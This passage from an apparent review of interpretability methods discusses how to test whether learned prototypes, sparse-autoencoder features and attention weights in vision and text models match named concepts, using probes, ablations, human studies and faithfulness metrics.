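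Duan and colleagues picked the best entry for each diagnosis on the same recordings they used to score it, so the single-entry scores are somewhat inflated. The inflation is probably small here, because for a diagnosis present in 4% of 15,000 recordings, the best of 8,192 unrelated entries would reach only about 0.55 by chance. With 150 recordings and six cases, it would reach about 0.9.

The comparison with the network's own vector is harder to interpret. The SAE has more than ten times as many candidates for the best single feature, and a control with 8,192 random directions would show how much that helps. Besides the use of the SAE, the two probes differ in that one received averages over the recording and the other received maximums.

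The labels came from keywords in machine-written reports, so Duan and colleagues also tested the SAE, without retraining it, on PTB-XL. This collection contains 21,799 ECGs from another country, labelled by cardiologists. On its broad diagnostic categories, the best entries averaged 0.825, while the best numbers in the network's own vector averaged 0.720. This is good evidence that the dictionary is useful beyond the data it came from. But the researchers appear to have searched for the best entries again on PTB-XL. A stricter test would take the entry chosen for each diagnosis in the first collection and score only that one on PTB-XL.

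They also tested something close to the fourth claim, about similarity. They averaged each entry's activation over the patients with each diagnosis, then compared these averages between diagnoses. Left bundle branch block was very similar to "wide QRS", a label based on how long each heartbeat's main wave lasts, which agrees with medical knowledge. But the block widens that wave, so many recordings carry both labels, and averages over overlapping sets of recordings will be similar even if the entries are meaningless. Leaving out the shared recordings would make this a better test.

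### Does "three" in dots carry over to fingers?

A prototype can match the concept "three" in pictures of dots but not in other kinds of pictures. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this kind of generality in 46 vision models in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They tested directions computed from labelled pictures, not learned prototypes, but their method could be adapted to prototypes.

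For the change from two to three, they used pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and computer-generated objects such as spheres. The test has three steps:

1. Within one kind of picture, pair each "two" with a "three" so that the total distance between paired vectors is as small as possible. This should roughly match the pictures on everything except number.
2. Subtract the vectors in each pair and average the differences. The result is the direction from two to three for that kind of picture.
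3. Measure the cosine similarity between this direction and individual differences, either from held-out pairs of the same kind or from pairs of another kind.

The baseline replaces the pairs in the last step with random pairs drawn from all the pictures together. With four kinds of picture, there are 16 comparisons per model, so Sonthalia and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 16. This Bonferroni correction is another way to deal with the selection problem.

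| Change | Above baseline within one kind of picture | Above baseline across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Almost every model had a consistent direction for "one more" within each kind of picture, but fewer than half of these directions carried over to other kinds. The change between dogs and horses probably transfers so well because the animals keep their shapes in both photographs and sketches. Three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no such visible feature.

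Transfer also depended on how the model was trained. In a model trained to classify labelled images, 8 of the 12 transfers between kinds of picture were no better than the baseline. In CLIP, all 12 were better, probably because the captions it learned from use the word "three" for all of these things. In general, the more consistent a model's directions were within each kind of picture, the better they transferred between kinds.

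However, beating the baseline is only weak evidence of a shared number concept. CLIP's similarities across kinds of picture ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them, so most of what its direction for dots encodes isn't shared with fingers or digits. Some of what is shared may not be number either. Three dots or spheres usually cover more of the picture than two, so a direction that encodes the area covered would also transfer between dots and spheres. Transfers to handwritten digits are better evidence, since a 3 doesn't contain more objects than a 2. The random pairs also differ from the real ones in both number and matching, so the baseline can't separate the two effects. Shuffling the number labels before matching would isolate the effect of number.

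The equivalent test for a prototype encoder is to choose the "three" prototype using pictures of dots, then report its AUROC separately for fingers, digits and spheres. Pooling the pictures could hide the fact that a prototype works on only one kind.

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about parts of objects, this time with real prototypes. In their encoder, 1,024 prototypes compete through softmax at every location in an image. The encoder keeps at most 16 of them per image and assigns each location to exactly one. Labels are used only in the test, where the encoder is given a labelled part in one image, such as a bird's wing, and has to find the same part in other images. DisParQ beat other methods that learn without labels on most measures, by up to 5.9 percentage points on the accuracy of the first result for birds.

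DisParQ also encodes each part's appearance in a separate code, which the search seems to use, so the result doesn't isolate the prototypes' contribution. Its training encourages the encoder to use all prototypes about equally often. Real parts aren't equally common, so a frequent part may be split among several prototypes while several rare parts share one.

### What data with known factors can show

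Researchers choose every factor in computer-generated data, so the labels are certain. The disentanglement and completeness scores that Singh and colleagues used for SysBinder depend on this. These scores suit blocks better than single prototypes, as the toy encoders show. The "red square" prototype matters equally for colour and shape, so its disentanglement is 0, while "red" matters only for colour and scores 1. But in an encoder with four prototypes, if a classifier for colour relies equally on "red" and "blue", completeness for colour is only 0.5. The encoder therefore scores lower for having one prototype per colour, which most people would consider ideal.

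Disentanglement scores also depend on which factors the dataset's designers listed. If they had listed "type of object" and "size" instead, with "red square" as one of the types, the "red square" prototype would score 1. A high score therefore means that the encoder divides the data the way the designers did. The designers also usually vary the factors independently, which removes the correlations that make real photographs difficult, such as the one between long hair and being a woman.

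A related approach is to plant features directly in artificial vectors. In the setup that Shi and colleagues describe, each vector h is a sum of known directions w_i multiplied by known feature values f_i:

h = f_1 w_1 + … + f_d w_d

A method recovers feature i if it can estimate f_i from h. The usual score is R², which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one that always gives the average of f_i.

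The score depends on the kind of readout the method uses. Suppose two features share one dimension, so that h = f_1 − f_2, and each is usually zero and otherwise positive. When only one is active, the sign of h shows which, so ReLU(h) recovers f_1 and ReLU(−h) recovers f_2. The R² of this readout approaches 1 as the features become rarer, while the best linear readout reaches only 0.5 for each. A feature can therefore be present but score poorly because the test used the wrong readout.

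Failure to recover planted features is usually more informative than success. Several SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments missed nearly all the planted features, even though the data followed the assumptions SAEs rely on. There is little reason to expect such a method to do better on a real network, where nobody knows whether those assumptions hold. Success shows that a method can work if real features are also sparse, independent and additive. Days of the week and hues, which form circles, don't fit that description.

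### What people see in the prototypes

Labels cover only the concepts someone thought to label, so some researchers ask people directly. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) is the most thorough early study. Part-prototype classifiers compare patches of an image with learned patches from training images, and justify a decision by showing the two side by side, as in "this is a cardinal because this part looks like that part". Earlier work had asked people to rate such explanations on fine-grained scales, which Davoodi and colleagues considered unreliable because people interpret the points on a scale differently.

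They instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to make simple choices. The workers had to pass a qualification test, and hidden check questions caught careless answers. The study covered six part-prototype classifiers and ACE, a method that finds visual concepts without labels, on pictures of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Davoodi and colleagues ran three tests:

| Question | Lowest result | Highest result |
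|---|---|---|
| Does the prototype show a relevant, identifying part? | 52% (SPARROW) | 95% (TesNet) |
| Does the matching region in a new image show the same thing? | 31% (ACE) | 43% (TesNet) |
| Can people predict the classifier's decision from its top ten prototypes? | 49% (ProtoPool) | 96% (ProtoPNet) |

The gap between the first two rows is the most important result. People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes, but they found them similar to what the network had matched with them less than half the time. A clear picture of a prototype is therefore weak evidence about what activates it. Davoodi and colleagues explain that these networks only have to tell classes apart, so an image needs to be closer to the right class's prototypes than to the others but doesn't have to look like them. On the cats and dogs, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with seven prototypes, one per class, even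 though the similarity was very low.

The high scores in the third row are weaker evidence that workers understood the prototypes than they seem. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so a worker could add up the confidence for each class without understanding the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images where the top ten prototypes led to the same decision as the full set. For ProtoPool, that was true of 12% of decisions on the bird images.

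These networks are small by current standards, and their prototypes belong to classes, unlike most prototypes in the encoders described so far. A later study, *Tell me why* (2025), used prototypes on top of a more recent kind of vision model. For each of 77 prototypes, it drew 50 samples at random from those where the prototype contributed to the prediction, rather than showing only the strongest. On average, 86% of a prototype's samples fit a single category, and for 17 prototypes, all of them did. The categories ranged from a bird's breast to "human".

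That 86% is a kind of precision, and nobody measured recall. A prototype whose samples all show a bird's breast might still miss most of the breasts in the collection. The category was also chosen because it fit the most samples, so it would be fairer to choose it using 25 samples and count the matches in the other 25.

People can edit prototypes as well as rate them. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a system that lets users split an inconsistent prototype in two. In its user study, 54 participants examined the ten prototypes that looked most inconsistent in collections of birds, cars or pets. Participants who agreed that a prototype was mixed sorted its patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else", and then judged the new prototypes. What counts as a match therefore depends partly on the user, which makes sense where people disagree about what belongs together.

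### Tying named concepts to example images

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of labelled concepts, such as "blond hair", and bases its final answer only on them. But a concept labelled "has stripes" may depend on the background instead, and users can't easily check. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) introduces models that add a layer of prototypes users can look at.

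The model cuts an image into parts, such as hair and nose, and compares each part with every prototype using dot products, which a softmax turns into weights. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the model predicts a part's concepts by averaging the prototypes' concepts using these weights. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar real image part.

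A single prototype can represent several concepts, such as "small", "cyan", "sphere" and "metal", and a concept such as "blue" belongs to several prototypes. An input is then "blue" if it looks like any of them, so the model doesn't need a separate prototype for each concept. For example, a "red square" prototype and a "red circle" prototype can together define "red", as long as people have supplied the labels that connect them.

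Users can check whether the picture in each row of the resulting table shows the concepts listed next to it. If it doesn't, they can correct the list or delete the prototype. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on handwritten digits after deliberately mislabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes learned the wrong label. Deleting them raised the accuracy of the predicted concepts on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The model reaches 99.2% when trained without the errors.

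On photographs of celebrities, concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, so the readable table lowers accuracy slightly. Correcting one concept in a digit image often fixed others too, because it ruled out every prototype that disagreed with the correction, but this didn't help with the faces.

The digit experiment shows that corrections work once someone has found the errors, but the main experiments don't test whether users can find them. A 3 labelled "1" is an obvious error, but one row of the table for faces pairs a picture of a nose with both "big nose" and "pointy nose", which people could reasonably dispute. The table also shows each prototype's own picture, not the image parts that select it. In Davoodi and colleagues' study, people approved of most prototypes but saw little resemblance between them and what the networks matched with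 them. Showing users a random sample of the parts that select each prototype would let them catch such mismatches too.

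## Changing prototypes and watching what the model does

Names and labels describe which inputs give a prototype a high weight, but a prototype can have a high weight without affecting the model's output. Later layers may not use the part of its value that differs from the others. If every value has 1 as its first entry and the next layer uses only that entry, the layer receives 1 whatever the weights are. The same information may also reach the output through a second prototype or a connection that bypasses the encoder. To find out whether a model relies on a prototype, researchers have to change the prototype and see what happens to the output.

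### The dispute over attention weights

A similar question about ordinary attention caused a dispute in 2019. Researchers often explained a text classifier's decision by highlighting the words with the highest attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held reliably for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word.

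For one negative film review, a trained recurrent network put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged. Across film reviews, the trained attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with a standard measure of each word's importance. In a simpler network that processes every word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. They suggest that the recurrent network mixes information between words, so a high weight at the position of "waste" may not reflect that word alone.

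Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the parts of a model that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

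They then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights, and succeeded on some tasks. They compared the two sets of weights by using each in a small network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

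The dispute was never clearly settled. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Researchers who still use attention to explain decisions now sometimes test those explanations. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) checks whether a prediction changes when the sentences with the most attention are removed.

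One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests, forcing all the attention weights to be equal, is especially useful for prototype encoders. On one news task, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights could explain very little there. In an encoder with fixed values, equal weights make z identical for every input, so a model that still performs well must be using information from something other than z.

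### Four edits to a single prototype

Each of the following edits makes a different prediction about a prototype named "zebra":

| Edit | Prediction if the name is right |
|---|---|
| Set its weight to zero and rescale the others | The model stops recognising zebras, and pictures without zebras are almost unaffected |
| Raise its weight | The model behaves as if a picture without a zebra contained one |
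| Replace its value with that of "horse" | The model treats zebras as horses |
| Edit the zebra in the input | The weight and the output change when the zebra disappears, but not when the grass behind it turns to sand |

Changing a prototype's weight or value tests what it passes on, but only editing the input tests what it responds to. A prototype with a "zebra" key and an "outdoor scene" value would therefore pass the input test as a zebra concept but fail the weight and value tests.

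It is also possible to test both ends together. Suppose that painting over the zebra lowers the model's probability for "zebra" from 0.8 to 0.1. If we repeat this while holding the prototype weights at their original values, and the probability returns to 0.7, most of the effect passes through the weights. Holding only the "zebra" weight then shows how much of it passes through that prototype. (ProtoT's developers ran a similar test in which they held all the weights.)

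It is safer to raise a prototype's weight only within the range that real inputs produce. If a prototype never gets more than 0.1 of the mixture on real inputs, setting its weight to 0.9 gives later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. A strange output is then weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

### Removing one prototype raises all the others

With softmax, an edit to one weight is never confined to that prototype. If we set a_i to zero, the other weights sum to 1 − a_i, and dividing by this total makes them sum to 1 again:

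a_j′ = a_j / (1 − a_i)

Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, exactly as if the prototype had been deleted before the softmax. In the first worked example, the weights were 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Removing the first prototype multiplies the other two weights by about 3.6, to 0.95 and 0.05, and z moves from (0.71, 0.27) to (−0.05, 0.95). If the first entry of z stands for "zebra" and the second for "grass", removing the zebra prototype more than triples the signal for grass.

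Without rescaling, z would be (−0.01, 0.27), which leaves "grass" unchanged. But the weights would sum to only 0.28, and later layers may never have received such a short vector. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescaled attention weights for this reason.

To see what removal does in general, write m for the mixture of all the other values after rescaling. The original output is z = a_i v_i + (1 − a_i)m, and after removal it is m. The change is therefore

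m − z = a_i(m − v_i)

The effect of removing a prototype depends on what replaces it as well as on the prototype itself. If v_i equals m, removal does nothing, however high the weight was. Raising the weight from a_i to b changes z by (b − a_i)(v_i − m), which moves z along the same line as removal but in the opposite direction. If everything after the encoder is linear, raising the weight can't reveal anything that removal didn't.

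Rescaling the remaining weights after a removal can also hide a prototype's importance. Suppose "zebra face" and "zebra body" each have a weight of 0.4 and "grass" has 0.2. Removing "zebra face" raises "zebra body" to 0.67, so the total zebra weight falls only from 0.8 to 0.67, and the model may still recognise the zebra easily. Removing both zebra prototypes leaves only "grass". A small effect from one removal is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, so researchers should also remove related prototypes as a group.

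According to the formula, removing the prototype has the same effect as keeping every weight and replacing v_i with m. As a control, we can keep the weights and replace v_i with other vectors, such as the average output over many inputs or the value of an unrelated prototype. If the signal for "zebra" falls by a similar amount each time, the loss of v_i is probably responsible. If "grass" rises only when m replaces v_i, that rise comes from the redistribution. No replacement is completely neutral, so it helps to try several.

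A further control is to remove a different prototype from the same input. Serrano and Smith ran a similar test on text classifiers, comparing the effect of removing the highest attention weight with that of removing a random one. Removing the highest weight almost always changed the output more, but it usually didn't change the decision, even in models that typically divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough for the right answer. A random weight is usually much smaller than the highest one, so a fairer control for prototypes would be to remove one of similar weight.

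Serrano and Smith also removed weights one at a time until the decision changed. They compared starting with the highest weights to starting with the weights for which a tiny change affects the output most. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, the second order changed the decision with fewer removals for more than half of the texts. This fits the formula, in which a large weight has little effect if its value resembles the rest of the mixture.

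Sparsemax can give one prototype all the weight. If that prototype is removed afterwards, no weight is left to rescale, so it has to be deleted before sparsemax computes the weights.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual measures for a group of features come from a benchmark of text tasks where people had marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, separate plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which pick out what the model actually relied on. They test faithfulness by removing the chosen passages or keeping only those. For a group R of prototypes, with p as the probability of the class the model originally predicted, the measures are:

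comprehensiveness = p(all prototypes) − p(all except R)

sufficiency = p(all prototypes) − p(only R)

Suppose the model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.90. Removing five chosen prototypes lowers it to 0.40, and keeping only those five gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the group mattered a lot. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the group was almost enough by itself. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value. Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so readers have to check which version a study uses.

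Neither measure tests whether the prototypes match human concepts. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warns that even passages people mark as evidence may not score well, because the scores depend on the model. Conversely, a group of prototypes that no person could name would score perfectly if the model relied on nothing else.

Rescaling also affects the two measures in a softmax encoder. If five prototypes have 20% of the weight between them, keeping only those five makes each weight five times as large. Such a mixture may never occur otherwise. Scoring random groups of prototypes with the same total weight would show how much of the result comes from rescaling.

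### A dictionary shared by several vision models

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) applied both measures to an SAE that describes several vision models with one shared dictionary. The SAE has 6,144 entries, and up to 32 are active for each part of an image. It also has a private dictionary for each model to capture what the shared one misses.

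Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on each model's features, then ran it on the SAE's reconstructions. For each image, they ranked the dictionary entries by their contribution to the correct class's score. With only the ten strongest shared entries, the classifier made the same prediction as with the full dictionary for 62% to 88% of images, depending on the model. With those ten removed, the predictions matched for only 26% to 48%. A dictionary of random orthogonal vectors did worse on both sufficiency (keeping only the top entries) and comprehensiveness (removing them).

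This is good evidence that a few entries contain most of what the classifier uses for a given image, but weaker evidence about what those entries mean. Ten entries chosen because they support "zebra" will tend to produce "zebra" whatever they represent, so the random dictionary is an essential comparison. But at most 768 vectors can be at right angles to one another in the 768-dimensional feature space, so the random dictionary was probably much smaller than the learned one. A fairer control would use as many random vectors as there are learned entries.

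Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also provide almost the same information here. Zhu and Luo calculate both from the class score rather than the probability, as a share of the original score, and a linear classifier adds up the entries' contributions. If ten entries contribute 8 points to a score of 10, removing them lowers the score by 8 and keeping only them lowers it by 2, so comprehensiveness is 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.2. Apart from a constant term in the classifier, the two sum to 1 whenever the original score is positive. The agreement percentages are more informative because they also depend on the scores of competing classes.

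Those percentages compare the edited reconstruction with the full reconstruction, which accounts for about 60% of the variation in the models' features. So they don't measure how often ten entries would reproduce a prediction made from the original features. Zhu and Luo also note that they tested only vision models and used only linear classifiers in their classification tests.

### Misleading pictures in accurate classifiers

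Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how far people can rely on the image patches that part-prototype classifiers display. They took ProtoViT, a design that recognises bird species, and replaced its prototypes with the most similar vectors from parts of other photographs. In one version these showed birds of species outside the original collection, and in another they showed cars. After some adjustment, the classifiers still worked well:

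| Underlying vision model | Original prototypes | Other birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The displayed explanations made no sense. For one correctly classified bird, the most important reason was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype matched black wings with black car doors. Like the networks in Davoodi and colleagues' study, the classifier only has to tell the classes apart, and it can apparently do that with vectors from car parts.

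People would notice a whole car, but a small patch of dark, shiny metal next to a dark wing can look convincing. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias, meaning that people who expect two patches to match find something in them that matches. The prototypes from other birds are arguably more worrying than those from cars, because they reduce accuracy by at most 4.8 points and would be much harder to spot.

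In another experiment, Baniecki and Biecek altered classifiers for skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small mark in the image usually reversed the prediction. The displayed explanation could hide the mark's influence, and sometimes pointed to a different conclusion than the prediction. Inspecting the prototypes' example images wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them contains the mark.

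Both experiments show that an accurate classifier can display pictures that fail to explain its decisions. They required full access to the model, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such misleading explanations. Removing a "headlight" prototype would probably change some bird predictions, because the altered classifier uses that vector. This would confirm that the prototype affects predictions, but not that "headlight" describes what it detects in birds.

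Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models as a defence. These models have no step that attaches training pictures to prototypes, so the car manipulation doesn't apply to them. A hidden mark might also be easier to notice, because people could compare the named concepts with the image, but Baniecki and Biecek knew of no tests of such models against hidden marks. They also mention ProtoPDebug, which lets people correct prototypes, much as Prototype-Grounded Concept Models do. Another method they mention ties prototypes to parts of objects and separates colour from other features.

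### When a prototype with two meanings passes

Removing a prototype can show that it matters and whether it makes an output more or less likely, but not that the prototype has only the meaning in its name. Suppose a prototype named "zebra" responds to both zebras and barcodes, and later layers use it to recognise both. If the tests include only zebra photographs, the prototype passes all of them. Removing it lowers the probability of "zebra", raising its weight restores that probability, and painting over the zebra lowers the weight.

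Adding random photographs may not be enough to expose the problem. In the example below, the change is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the output probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1:

| Photographs | Number | Average change after removal | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Barcodes | 300 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Everything else | 9,600 | 0.005 | 48 |

The average change is 0.4 for zebras and about 0.014 for all other photographs, so the prototype looks almost 30 times as important for zebras. But zebras account for only 22% of the total change. Reporting only the two averages would make "zebra" look like a far more complete name for the prototype than it is.

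Four side effects help to catch this:

- **Changes where the concept is absent.** The test should include inputs that activate the prototype but don't fit its name, chosen in proportion to their weight.
- **Changes in every output.** Measuring only the probability of "zebra" would miss a fall in "barcode".
- **Outputs that rise with the weight.** If raising the weight on a picture of an empty field makes both "zebra" and "barcode" more likely, the value supports both.
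- **Performance on unrelated inputs.** A general loss of accuracy suggests that the prototype does something broader than its name implies, or that the edit has damaged the model.

Some side effects of an edit are consistent with the prototype's name. Removing "zebra" should also make "stripes" less likely, and it may make "horse" more likely because the rescaling gives the "horse" prototype more weight. So researchers should write down in advance which outputs they expect to change, and use the replacement control to check whether unexpected changes come from the rescaling. If an edit changes a whole group of prototypes, as Chen and colleagues' image edits did, it can't show which prototype caused a side effect.

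Even if removing a prototype has no unexpected side effects, its name may be wrong when two concepts nearly always occur together. In a collection of photographs where most women have long hair and few men do, removing a "long hair" prototype could have almost the same effect as removing a "woman" prototype. To tell them apart, researchers have to edit the input, for example by shortening a woman's hair in a photograph without changing anything else about her. If the weight of a prototype named "woman" then falls sharply, the name was wrong, even if the model relies on that prototype to recognise women.
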